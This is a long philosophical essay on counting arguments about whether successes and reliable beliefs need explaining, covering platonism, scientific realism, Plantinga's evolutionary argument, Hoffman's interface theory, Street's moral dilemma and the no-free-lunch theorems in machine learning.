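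Bhogal's suspicion of circularity seems fair. He also reports that, for some striking facts in mathematics, Baras admits he doesn't know what justifies expecting an explanation. But neither view implies that a success needs explaining just because the target was small. If Baras is right, "success requires an explanation" is shorthand for a claim about rival hypotheses, which has to be defended case by case. If Bhogal is right, some patterns call for explanation in themselves, but truth is not obviously such a pattern, since nobody can tell that twenty answers are all correct by looking at the answers alone.

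Likelihoods are harder to apply where we have no experience. Derek Parfit argued that fewer than one in a billion billion of the possible initial conditions would have produced a universe complex enough for life, and that this supports the existence of many universes. We have no experience of universes receiving their initial conditions, as we do of coins landing. As Baras notes, it is difficult even to say what the probability of such a condition means. Parfit's argument therefore needs a defence of step 3 that the arguments about the coin and the die do not.

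### Why would mathematicians be right?

In 1989 the philosopher Hartry Field used the demand for explanation against platonism, the view that numbers and other mathematical objects exist independently of our minds. He was developing an argument that Paul Benacerraf had published in 1973. Most platonists hold that mathematical objects don't cause anything, but that mathematicians still know a great deal about them. They are therefore committed to the view that a vast number of mathematicians' beliefs match the facts about these objects.

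Baras (2016), in *Our reliability is in principle explainable*, compares this match to two coins that land the same way a hundred times in a row. Such a run would give us a strong reason to give up the theory that the coins are unconnected. Platonism seems to make mathematicians and mathematical facts unconnected in the same way. The argument concludes that platonists have to give up part of their view, perhaps the claim that mathematical facts are independent of us. It does not conclude that 2 + 2 might be 5. Baras acknowledges that we can see two coins match, but have no independent way to check mathematicians' beliefs against the mathematical facts. That match is instead implied by the platonist's own theory.

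The philosopher Mark Balaguer replies on the platonist's behalf by supposing that every consistent mathematical theory is true of some mathematical objects. Mathematicians then need only avoid contradicting themselves to describe something that exists. Balaguer thus denies step 2, since the target now includes every consistent theory. His reply does not explain why people are good at avoiding contradictions, and Joshua Schechter has raised the same challenge about logic.

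Baras offers a more general reply, which relies on the common view that mathematical truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. Normally, separate explanations of two things don't explain why they match. But if one of the two coins has heads on both sides, we need only explain why the other one kept landing heads. Let *A* be what mathematicians believe, *B* the mathematical facts and *E* an explanation of the beliefs. If *B* is necessary, its probability is 1, so

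$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid E) = P(A \mid E).$$

On this view, if psychologists or biologists can show that mathematicians were very likely to hold the beliefs they do, that explains why the mathematicians are right.

Schechter had objected to replies of this kind with a story about the New York subway. In the story, the number of riders was prime on every day in March, and we can explain why each rider did or did not travel. Together, the explanations would imply that the numbers were prime, yet it would still seem mysterious that they all were. Baras answers that a satisfactory explanation has to make the whole combination of trips likely, and that these explanations might make each trip likely but would leave the combination extremely unlikely.

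Even so, his reply seems too easy. Imagine a hypnotist who knows no arithmetic but has a lifelong fixation about which of twenty large numbers are prime, and who makes a subject share his beliefs. His fixation made her beliefs nearly inevitable, and whether a number is prime could not have been otherwise, so Baras's standard would count a perfect score as explained. But it would plainly be a fluke. If such fixations get each answer right half the time, only about one in a million would get all twenty right, and the necessity of the correct answers doesn't improve those odds. Baras himself suspects that something has gone wrong, perhaps because the platonist assumes from the start that her own beliefs are true.

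Others think there was never a genuine problem. In *What is the Benacerraf Problem?*, Justin Clarke-Doane (2016) argues that no intelligible problem meets all the conditions philosophers have placed on this one. *Modal Security* (2020) examines a principle that would also remove the challenge. It says that evidence that undermines a belief without showing it to be false must give us a reason to doubt either that the belief is safe (it could not easily have been false) or that it is sensitive (we would not have held it if it had been false). A missing explanation seems to give us no reason to doubt either when the truths are necessary and our beliefs are stable. The hypnotist is a difficulty for this principle too, because his subject's beliefs could not easily have been false, yet she should surely stop trusting them once she learns where they came from.

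### The success of science

Hilary Putnam made the best-known argument that the success of science needs explaining. In *Mathematics, Matter and Method* (1975), he wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Realism here is the view that the theories of mature sciences are at least approximately true, including what they say about things nobody can see, such as electrons. This no-miracles argument resembles the reasoning about the student, because a true theory would pass test after test and most false theories would not.

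But science has produced many false theories that passed tests. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed several, including the theories that heat is a fluid and that light is waves in an all-pervading ether. If false theories succeed fairly often, a theory's success is weaker evidence that it is true than twenty right answers are that a person knows the answers.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen denied that the success of science is surprising, and he compared theories to animals. Mice run from cats because mice that didn't run left no descendants, so we need not suppose that the first mouse recognised its enemy. In the same way, scientists discard theories that fail, so the theories we have now are the ones that succeeded.

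If a million people guess every answer on the twenty-question yes/no test, there is about a 61% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. If the organiser sends everyone else home, that selection explains why those who remain did so well, but each remaining guesser still has only a 50% chance of getting the twenty-first question right. Now suppose ten people who know the subject, and are right 90% of the time, take the test along with the million guessers. On average, the perfect scorers will include about 1.2 experts and 0.95 guessers, and they will get the next question right about 72% of the time.

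Discarding failures explains why surviving theories fit the tests they have already faced, but not why they pass new ones. For example, general relativity dates from 1915, and a century later physicists detected the gravitational waves it implied. Van Fraassen can answer that surviving theories describe real regularities in what we observe. This is a good answer, but he can then no longer compare successful theories to lucky guessers. He and Putnam would then agree that something has made true predictions more likely, and disagree about whether theories are also right about what nobody can observe.

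The calculation with ten experts also shows why the no-miracles argument needs another premise. How much we can learn from a perfect score depends on how many experts took the test, and Putnam doesn't estimate how many of the theories scientists propose are true. Colin Howson made this objection in *Hume's Problem* (2000).

In 1903 the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce noticed that how well a filter works depends on the candidates it is given. In lectures at Harvard, he observed that a physicist could form trillions of trillions of hypotheses about a phenomenon, yet hits on roughly the right one within a dozen guesses. If 10²⁴ hypotheses are weighted equally, picking out one takes about 80 bits of information, and allowing a dozen guesses reduces that by fewer than four bits. Going through them all at one per second would take about two million times the age of the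 universe. Peirce concluded that people have an instinct for guessing right, much as a newly hatched chick pecks at food without first considering every theory of what to do. He thought this instinct was highly fallible, but not overwhelmingly more often wrong than right.

Peirce was probably right that scientists don't draw their guesses evenly from everything they could have thought of. But he was thinking of the physicists who succeeded, and some problems took centuries. Scientists also don't have to reject hypotheses one at a time. Checking the units eliminated 120 of the 121 equations of the form E = m^*a* c^*b* at once. So some of his 80 bits may come from methods that anyone can learn, and we can't infer from the size of the space how much has to come from instinct.

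### Do true and false beliefs have the same kinds of cause?

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor criticised historians who accept a true belief as the natural result of good reasoning and look for social or psychological causes only when a belief is false. Popper had criticised a similar habit when he attacked the doctrine of manifest truth. But Bloor's remedy was a principle of symmetry, which holds that the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs. This principle rules out both the historians' asymmetry and Yudkowsky's.

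The chemist Joseph Priestley thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier thought that they combine with oxygen. Under Bloor's principle, a historian should ask the same questions about both men, such as where each trained, what instruments he used and what he saw in his laboratory, rather than explain Priestley's belief by his stubbornness and Lavoisier's by the existence of oxygen.

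Laudan disagreed. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he proposed that sociologists should explain a belief only when its rational merits don't, and in 1981 he attacked Bloor's programme directly. His main complaint concerned the distinction between rational and irrational beliefs, which is different from the distinction between true and false ones. If one person believes something after weighing the evidence and another because of a dream, the causes of their beliefs differ in kind, and a historian who treats them alike will get the history wrong.

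Bloor and Laudan each seem partly right. Bloor's symmetry holds in single cases. If someone guesses her way through a test, her right answer to question 7 and her wrong answer to question 8 have the same cause. The symmetry fails for long runs, because guessing explains ten right answers out of twenty well and twenty out of twenty very badly. A long run of true beliefs points to a process that responds to the facts, and the difference between such a process and guessing is close to the one Laudan wanted to keep. Priestley's process also responded to the facts, and a single false conclusion is no evidence that it didn't.

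### Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true

In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language and mind, argued that nobody could be wrong about most things. Suppose an interpreter with no dictionary meets a speaker of an unknown language. If she utters a certain word whenever a rabbit runs past, he will take her to believe that a rabbit is there. If he supposed that she was nearly always mistaken, he would have no way to work out what any of her beliefs were about. Davidson thought a mind full of false beliefs about rabbits, rain and trees was impossible, not just hard to interpret, because in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever normally causes it.

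He had earlier illustrated the point in *Thought and Talk* (1975) with the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. He asked whether we can be certain they were thinking about the earth at all if they had no idea that it is a large, cool, solid body that circles a hot star. The example goes rather far, since people could surely point at the ground and be wrong about its shape. But a weaker version of the claim is plausible. A student who writes E = m³c⁻⁴ is wrong about energy only if E stands for energy in her mind, which requires her to have some true beliefs about energy, such as that moving things have it.

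If Davidson is right, step 2 fails for whole minds. Most of the supposed minds whose beliefs are nearly all false would not have beliefs at all, so nobody should count them. Critics reply by imagining that scientists removed a woman's brain last night and connected it to a computer that feeds it false experiences. Her word "tree" still means tree, because she learned it from trees, but there are no trees where she now seems to see them. Davidson could answer that she still has many true beliefs, including that trees have roots and that she was once a child.

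But Davidson's argument gives us little reason to trust our beliefs about difficult questions. Someone can have thousands of true beliefs about rain and rabbits and still be wrong about what causes inflation. So his claim is compatible with Williams's view that people are often wrong about complicated public matters. It counts only against the stronger view that beliefs in general are usually wrong.

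### A test for proving too much

We can check whether a counting argument proves too much by applying the same five steps to a similar case that is known to have succeeded and seeing which premise differs. If none does, the argument would have predicted failure in that case too, so it gives no reason to predict failure in the new one.

Suppose a critic argues that a translator's version of a 300-word letter will be wrong because almost none of the possible strings of 300 words is an acceptable translation. The translator has already translated a thousand such letters well. Those letters had the same configuration space, and an even measure gave their acceptable translations equally little weight. Step 4 was false for them because she knows both languages. It is false for the new letter for the same reason, so the critic's prediction fails.

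If the new letter is in a script that nobody can read, the prediction is much more reasonable. The space and the target are the same size as before, but the translator's knowledge no longer makes hitting the target more likely. The critic should therefore cite the unreadable script rather than the number of possible strings.

A critic may reply that the known success was a special case because something selected for it. That is the right sort of reply, but he must then show that nothing comparable is at work in the new case. He has to argue that *p* in the earlier formula, the chance that a process favouring the target is at work, or *r*, the chance that such a process succeeds, is low there, not just that selection could fail.

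The explanatory reading needs a different control, a success known to have been luck. Every few weeks someone wins a national lottery with a ticket that had one chance in many millions. If improbability alone showed that something had favoured the winner, every win would be proof of cheating. Unlike the student's perfect score, a lottery win was likely to happen to somebody, because millions of people bought tickets, and usually no credible hypothesis favours this winner over the rest. There are exceptions, such as Tommy Tipton, who won a share of a Colorado jackpot in 2005. He got his numbers from his brother Eddie, who had written the code that drew them.

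## Whether unguided evolution would produce reliable minds

Davidson thought that nobody could have a mind full of false beliefs. Alvin Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, argues that such minds are possible, and that if nobody guided evolution we have no good reason to think our own are any better. Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, has defended versions of this argument since 1991. He doesn't dispute evolution. His target is the combination of evolution (*E*) with naturalism (*N*), the belief that there is no God or anything like God. He asks how probable it is, given both, that human minds are reliable (*R*), meaning that the great bulk of their beliefs are true. The argument runs as follows:

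1. Natural selection acts on what organisms do. It acts on what they believe only so far as their beliefs affect what they do.
2. Many different sets of beliefs and desires would produce the same useful behaviour, and in many of them the beliefs are false.
3. So the probability of *R*, given *N* and *E*, is either low or impossible to estimate.
4. Anyone who accepts *N* and *E* and sees this has a reason to doubt *R*.
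5. She therefore has a reason to doubt everything her mind tells her, including *N* and *E*.

Darwin raised a similar worry in an 1881 letter, where he asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind. He was probably thinking of religious and philosophical convictions rather than everyday ones.

Plantinga's example is a prehistoric man called Paul who sees a tiger and runs away. Paul may believe that the tiger is dangerous. Or he may want to pet it and believe that running away is the best way to do so, or he may take the tiger for the signal that starts a race. Any of these would save his life. This is a counting argument in which the configuration space is all the sets of beliefs and desires that would make Paul run, and the target is the sets in which the beliefs are true.

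### A thousand independent beliefs

Plantinga makes two estimates. The milder one depends on whether the content of a belief (what the belief says about the world) has any influence on behaviour. He gives this a probability of 0.3, because he thinks that if a belief is a structure in the brain, its electrical and chemical properties move the muscles and its content does no work. If content does have an influence, he puts the chance of reliable minds at 0.9, and if it doesn't, at 0.2. So

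$$P(R) = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41.$$

He calls these figures very rough approximations. In a note, he adds that if content has an even chance of mattering, the probability rises to 0.55, which is no longer low.

The other estimate is far more dramatic. Plantinga argues that a brain state has the same effects on behaviour whether the belief that goes with it is true or false, so any given belief is as likely to be false as true. Suppose a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, and its mind counts as reliable if at least three quarters of them are true. The chance of that is

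$$\sum_{k=750}^{1000} \binom{1000}{k}\, 2^{-1000} \approx 7 \times 10^{-59},$$

which agrees with Plantinga's figure of less than 10⁻⁵⁸. It is the chance of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the beliefs are independent. Suppose instead that one mechanism produces all 1,000 beliefs with a fixed but completely unknown accuracy. Under Huemer's rule, we put equal weights on the possible values of the accuracy, since it explains how many beliefs are true. Any single belief still has an even chance of being true. But the number of true beliefs is now equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, so the chance of at least 750 is 251/1,001, or about 25%.

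| How the beliefs arise | Chance that any one is true | Chance that at least 750 of 1,000 are true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate coin flip for each | 50% | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| One mechanism, with any accuracy from 0 to 100% | 50% | 25% |
| One mechanism, either 90% or 10% accurate | 50% | 50% |

Real beliefs are much more like the last two rows. Someone who sees well enough to spot a tree on her left will usually be right about the tree on her right as well.

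Dropping the assumption that beliefs are independent doesn't fully answer Plantinga. If each of 1,000 beliefs has an even chance of being true, then on average 500 will be true, and the chance that at least 750 are true can't exceed two thirds, no matter how the beliefs are connected. A critic who wants to show that reliable minds are very probable must also dispute the one-half probability.

Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, objects to Plantinga's assumption that each belief has a probability of one half of being true. Imagine an animal that lives where half of the unfamiliar creatures it meets are predators. If its belief "this is a predator" is true only half the time, then by Bayes's theorem it forms this belief just as often when the creature is harmless as when it is dangerous. Assuming one half therefore means assuming that the animal's senses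 tell it nothing about predators, which is what Plantinga set out to show. Marques Segundo compares this to an employer whose novice watchman has just reported arresting a criminal. The employer gives that report and every future one a probability of one half, multiplies the halves together and fires the watchman as unreliable.

### Why accurate beliefs might pay

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that Plantinga spreads probability over every set of beliefs he can imagine, whereas selection acts only on the few variants that actually arise. Zebras lack machine guns because no ancestral zebra had one, not because machine guns would be less useful against lions than running away. Likewise, Plantinga's hypothetical Paul, who believes that running away is a way of petting tigers, matters only if some of his ancestors had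 brains that produced such beliefs.

Fitelson and Sober also deny that beliefs must cause behaviour for selection to improve them. A single gene can make people resistant to malaria and also anaemic. Neither trait causes the other, but selection for resistance also spreads anaemia. If the same brain processes produce both behaviour and beliefs, selection on behaviour could affect beliefs in the same way. They concede that reliable minds would be improbable if belief and behaviour had no causal connection at all.

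*Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* (Boudry and Vlerick, 2014) explains why accurate beliefs help, using the example of an early human who believes that a mushroom is safe and eats it. Plantinga is right that the same brain state would move his hand to his mouth whether the belief was true or false, but whether he survives depends on whether the mushroom is safe. People who form this belief mostly when the mushroom is safe will therefore leave more descendants than people who form it at random. Even a small advantage can be enough for the more reliable mechanism to spread. In a large population, a variant that leaves 1% more offspring than its rivals each generation will grow from 1% of the population to over 99% in 1,000 generations.

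Plantinga replies that animals that flee predators need something in their nervous systems that tracks predators, but it doesn't have to be a true belief, or a belief at all. He grants that a brain state may have spread because it caused useful behaviour, but denies that its content must therefore be true. He compares beliefs with dreams, since any good a dream does the sleeper doesn't depend on the dream being true. *Naturalism Defeated*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, covers a book of eleven critics and Plantinga's replies. The reviewer finds him returning repeatedly to this gap between content and behaviour, and complains that nobody in the book discusses Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who had already tried to explain how the truth of a belief can contribute to an organism's success.

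Boudry and Vlerick reply that bacteria do well without beliefs, just as worms do well without wings, but a bird still needs good wings. Likewise, an animal that acts on beliefs will often go wrong if they are false. They also deny that a brain state could have just any content. In an example they borrow from Law (2012), *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, an inner state regularly makes thirsty people walk five miles south. That state is probably the belief that there is water five miles south, and almost certainly not the belief that there is water five miles north.

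This seems right, and it shows what is wrong with Paul's odder beliefs. If he thinks that running away is how to pet an animal, he will also run from the dog he wants to pet. Suppose a false belief has an even chance of leading to the right action in each new situation. The chance that it does so in twenty situations in a row is about one in a million. So false beliefs whose errors always cancel out are also rare among possible beliefs.

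Plantinga has a better example, in which Paul thinks that every plant and animal is a witch. This mistake would make no difference to what he does, so selection could not remove it. But when Paul believes that a large witch with teeth is coming towards him, he is right about its size, its teeth and its direction. Whether his beliefs are "mostly false" depends on whether we give him credit for being partly right. Still, the example shows that selection can't be trusted to correct mistakes that never affect behaviour, and beliefs about metaphysics may well include some such mistakes. Plantinga also notes that survival never depended on proving Gödel's theorems.

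### The claim that fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman denies that animals benefit from accurate perception even in a task as basic as finding food. Hoffman and Singh (2012) report that in simulated evolutionary games, perceptual systems tuned only to fitness routinely outcompete those tuned to truth. They explain that a resource's value depends on the animal, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the state of the world.

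A game shows how this can happen. An animal must choose between two patches, each with a whole number of grams of salt from one to eight, all equally likely. Three to six grams is worth ten points, and any other amount is worth nothing. The animal sees only two colours. If it sees red for one to four grams and green for five to eight, each colour is good half the time, so it can only guess and averages 5 points. If it sees green for three to six grams and red for everything else, it finds a good patch whenever there is one, and averages 7.5. The descendants of animals that see the second way will take over, even though their colours no longer tell them which patch has more salt.

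In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues compare two strategies. One uses what the animal perceives to estimate the true state of the world, then acts on the estimate. The other makes no estimate and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. They prove, as a general result, that the payoff strategy does consistently better, and that its advantage grows with the number of different things the animal can perceive. Hoffman concludes that what we see resembles the icons on a computer desktop, which are useful but look nothing like the machinery behind them.

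This result is partly due to how the contest is set up, because a strategy that maximises expected payoff can't lose a contest scored by expected payoff. The truth strategy is also handicapped by acting only on its best guess. Suppose a rustle in the grass means wind 60% of the time and a snake 40% of the time. An animal using the truth strategy concludes that it was the wind and stays put, while one that weighs the payoffs runs away. But an animal that accurately believed there was a 40% chance of a snake would run too.

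The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects that we have to say what a perception represents before we can call it true or false. If green means "a healthy amount of salt", the tuned animal in the game always perceives correctly. Leiter (2019) published Hoffman's response to Cohen in *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*.

The most damaging criticism is that real animals use the same eyes for many purposes. Suppose that on hot days our animal needs five to eight grams of salt instead of three to six.

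| What the animal sees | Ordinary days | Hot days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two colours: 1–4 g and 5–8 g | 5 | 7.5 |
| Two colours: 3–6 g and all other amounts | 7.5 | 5 |
| Four colours: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 g | 7.5 | 7.5 |

With two colours, the tuned animal loses on hot days exactly what it gains on ordinary ones. An animal needs at least four colours to get the best score on both kinds of day, and together these form a coarse but accurate scale of salt levels.

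In 2022, Berke and colleagues also found in simulations that when organisms had many tasks and one fixed way of perceiving, the fittest perceived the world accurately. Dalla Riva proves in a recent preprint, *Between Interface and Truth*, that the best fixed way of perceiving keeps exactly those distinctions that the animal's tasks require, as far as its capacity allows. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task. The proof doesn't show that animals see everything as it is. In the salt game, for example, one gram and two grams still look the same. The proof also assumes that animals can't retune their perception for each task. Hoffman and Singh had raised the question of many tasks in 2012. They guessed that more tasks wouldn't make perception more truthful, but said the question would stay open until someone built detailed models.

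Another theorem by Prakash and colleagues, from 2020, is itself a counting argument. As Dalla Riva describes it, the payoffs for a single task almost never preserve structure such as the order from less to more, and the chance that they do approaches zero as the number of possible states grows. For example, with ten amounts of salt and ten different payoffs, only one of 3.6 million possible pairings makes the payoff rise steadily with the amount. But a measure that treats all pairings alike ignores the fact that payoffs depend on bodies and chemistry, so four grams of salt is usually worth about as much as five.

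### Street's dilemma about moral truth

A false belief about a tiger can get someone killed, but it is much harder to see how a mistake about moral truth could have a similar effect.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the American philosopher Sharon Street uses this difficulty to argue against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values. She starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks, for example, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. She then asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truths.

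If they say that there is no relation, then our values could be correct only by luck, as if someone set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides take the boat. Street thinks this luck would be extraordinary, given how many different things it is logically possible for a creature to value. This is the five-step argument applied to moral truth.

Realists might instead say that our ancestors did better because they could recognise moral truths. Street answers that there is a simpler biological explanation. Parents who felt bound to look after their children left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not they had such a duty. Like the platonists' numbers in the Benacerraf-Field challenge, moral truths as most realists conceive of them don't cause anything, so they can't have made people who got them wrong less likely to survive.

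David Enoch (2010), a realist, replies that selection could have led us towards moral truth without anyone detecting that truth. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection made us value what helps us survive, so it made us value something that really is good. It did so as a side effect, just as selection for malaria resistance also spread anaemia.

An obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth to explain how we know moral truths. He can answer that people who defend the reliability of eyesight also assume that there are tigers. A case from Darwin is harder to answer. In *The Descent of Man*, he suggested that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher in that society could argue that whatever serves the hive is good, and that her people's moral beliefs are reliable because selection made them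 value what serves the hive. If she and Enoch disagree about what everyone ought to do, at least one of them is wrong, yet both have given the same defence. Enoch's reply explains how we could be reliable if his starting assumption is true, but it gives no independent reason to prefer his assumption to hers.

Street herself concludes that value depends on what we value. In the counting argument's terms, she makes the target depend on the beliefs about value we already have.

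### Can anyone trust an argument that minds are unreliable?

Plantinga compares someone who accepts both naturalism and evolution to someone who buys a thermometer and then learns that the factory's owner hates technology and makes some of his instruments unreliable. The buyer can't say how likely her thermometer is to be accurate, but she shouldn't trust it. A person with the same doubt about her own mind couldn't test it independently, because she would have to rely on it to read the results.

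Fitelson and Sober reply that a low probability is not by itself a reason for doubt. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full deck is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it shouldn't conclude that the deck was incomplete. Similarly, people may have other grounds for thinking that their minds work. Being unable to estimate a probability matters even less. Hardly anyone could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, and nobody doubts relativity for that reason. And even if we had to give up the belief that the great bulk of our beliefs are true, we might still be justified in believing that at least half of them are. In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) admitted an error in a separate argument they had criticised, but maintained that the one discussed here was unaffected.

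The thermometer is a good analogy for a mind that nobody has ever checked against anything, but sight and touch can check each other. If both answered yes/no questions about the shapes of objects by coin flip, they would agree on twenty questions in a row about one time in a million. In practice they agree constantly, which strongly suggests that something connects their answers, and the simplest explanation is the shapes themselves. Boudry and Vlerick make a similar point about science, that evolutionary theory came from several generations of people who had microscopes, fossils and mathematics and could correct each other's mistakes, not from unaided intuition.

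Plantinga would answer that we rely on memory to know that sight and touch agreed, and on reasoning to draw any conclusion from their agreement. This is true, but theists have the same problem. Someone who trusts her mind because she believes God is no deceiver used that mind to reach that belief. The forum post *Probabilistic self-defeat arguments* adds that if we also count the possible creators who would give their creatures false beliefs, belief in a creator might defeat itself too. *Does the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism Defeat God's Beliefs?* (Hendricks and Anderson 2020) reports a further difficulty, found by Tyler Wunder. Many theists think that if God exists, he exists necessarily. In that case naturalism couldn't have been true, and it makes little sense to call reliable minds improbable given naturalism.

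Whether people can trust their own argument that most minds are unreliable depends on which minds they mean. Manheim can say that most possible sets of preferences contain cycles without worrying about his own, because his weren't picked at random from all the possible sets. But someone who says that minds formed like hers are mostly wrong has given herself a reason to doubt that claim. It could still be true, just as a man who decides he is too drunk to judge anything may well be right, even though he can't rely on that decision.

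Hoffman faces a version of this problem. Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* argues that his theory contradicts itself. Biologists learned about evolution by looking at animals and fossils, so if perception doesn't show us the world, we have less reason to believe the evolutionary theory he started from. He could say his theorem shows only that the usual view of perception conflicts with evolutionary theory, but then he would have to leave open which of the two is wrong.

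The explanatory reading avoids this problem because it starts from the premise that many of our beliefs are true, and the question is why they are. It can't persuade anyone who doubts that premise, but it gives them no new reason to doubt it. Plantinga also believes that our minds are reliable, and thinks God best explains why. On this point, he and the naturalist disagree only about which selection process favoured true beliefs.

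Fitelson and Sober doubt that theism wins this comparison. Saying that God wanted whatever happened makes any outcome certain, but the same move would replace quantum mechanics with the theory that God chose the result of each experiment. They also think that what needs explaining is more specific than *R*, namely that people are good at some kinds of judgement and make systematic errors in others. We should expect this pattern if selection improved minds mainly where mistakes reduced survival or reproduction. It is less clear why a God who made human minds in the image of his own would have left the errors in.

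## What theorems about learning say

Anyone who learns from experience has to draw conclusions about cases she hasn't seen, and the ones she has seen always fit more than one rule. Computer scientists have proved theorems about this problem that apply to every learner, whether animal, scientist or program.

### Three switches and a lamp

Suppose three switches, A, B and C, control a lamp. The switches have eight settings, and the lamp is either on or off in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible wirings. A learner has tried five settings. The lamp was on with all three switches up, with only A and B up, and with only A and C up. It was off with only B and C up, and with all three down. She hasn't tried the three settings with only one switch up. The lamp could be on or off in each, so 2³ = 8 of the 256 wirings fit what she has seen.

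Most people would guess that the lamp follows switch A, and so predict on, off, off. All three predictions are right under one of the eight wirings, two are right under three wirings, one is right under another three, and none is right under the last. That is 12 correct predictions out of 24, or 50%. Any other set of predictions gets the same average, because for each untried setting the lamp is on in half of the eight wirings.

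David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it, every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen cases if all possible yes/no problems count equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version for any number of labels. With ten labels, every learner is wrong 90% of the time on average. The proof depends on the fact that if all functions from cases to labels are equally likely, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others.

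This explains why the theorem is so bleak. Evidence normally selects among hypotheses, because true ones are more likely to survive it than false ones. Here the learner's evidence has eliminated 248 of the 256 wirings, yet she knows nothing about the three settings she has not observed. To weight all wirings equally is to assume that evidence about one setting is irrelevant to the others, so the choice of measure in step 3 of the five-step argument also settles step 4.

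A learner can therefore do better than chance only if she favours some of the rules that fit her data over others, and the world happens to suit her preference. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias. Nobody could generalise without one, so unlike a cognitive bias, it isn't a fault.

The theorem would imply that learning fails in practice only if the problems people face were spread evenly over all possible functions. It is no reason for pessimism either, since a learner who always predicted the opposite of what seemed reasonable would also average 50%. Goldblum and colleagues describe a related theorem, which states that for every learner there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. No learner can therefore be good at everything, but one could still be good at everything anyone wants to learn.

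### A world of noise

The main objection to the no-free-lunch theorem is that giving all functions equal weight amounts to assuming that the world is random noise. Nobody could learn from experience in such a world, as with Huemer's sequences of As and Bs. Lattimore and Hutter point out that even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea of noise precise. The complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million ones have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. So if all possible problems are equally likely, a problem picked at random almost certainly has no pattern to find.

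Real data are very different from randomly labelled data. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in image and tabular datasets, counting the network's size as part of the compressed file. The labels shrank so much that the researchers could reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that all possible labellings were equally likely.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges compares the use of no-free-lunch theorems against machine learning to the creationist argument that evolution could never find a working protein. People who make either argument treat the search as a random draw from an enormous space and ignore the similarities among the things that work. This is a fair criticism of how people use the theorems, though the theorems are correct.

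However, uneven weights help a learner only if they make the settings she has tried informative about those she hasn't. A workshop could always connect the lamp to switch A in the five settings our learner has tried, and flip a coin for each of the other three. Its wirings would be far from evenly spread over the 256, but she would still get only half of her predictions right on average.

### Giving simpler rules more weight

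Simplicity can provide such a connection. For each of the eight wirings that fit the learner's data, the table gives the shortest rule that uses only the switches and the words "and", "or" and "not". Each letter in a rule halves that rule's weight.

| Lamp with only A, only B, only C up | Shortest rule | Letters | Share of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on, off, off | A | 1 | 47% |
| off, off, off | A and (B or C) | 3 | 12% |
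| on, on, off | A or (B and not C) | 3 | 12% |
| on, off, on | A or (C and not B) | 3 | 12% |
| off, on, off | (A and C) or (B and not C) | 4 | 6% |
| off, off, on | (A and B) or (C and not B) | 4 | 6% |
| on, on, on | A or ((B or C) and not (B and C)) | 5 | 3% |
| off, on, on | (B or C) and (A or not (B and C)) | 5 | 3% |

If these weights are right, someone who predicts that the lamp follows switch A will be correct about 75% of the time on average, instead of 50%.

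In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a similar weighting for everything a computer can print. Imagine feeding a computer a program chosen by coin flips. The weight of a string *x* is the probability that the output begins with *x*:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where *p* runs over the programs whose output begins with *x*, leaving out any that merely add digits to a program already counted, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program in bits. Strings with short programs get most of the weight. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference.

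Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is a free lunch with Solomonoff's weights, meaning that some learner makes fewer than 50% errors on the unseen cases if the number of possible cases is large enough. They call this result extremely weak because it doesn't show that the advantage is large. Also, no computer can calculate the weights exactly.

The learner also needs suitable examples. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen four-digit strings of zeros and ones, from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. A learner who has seen only the first eight has seen only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is then that the label is always 0, which is wrong for the other eight. With a random selection of examples, the learner would very probably find the right rule.

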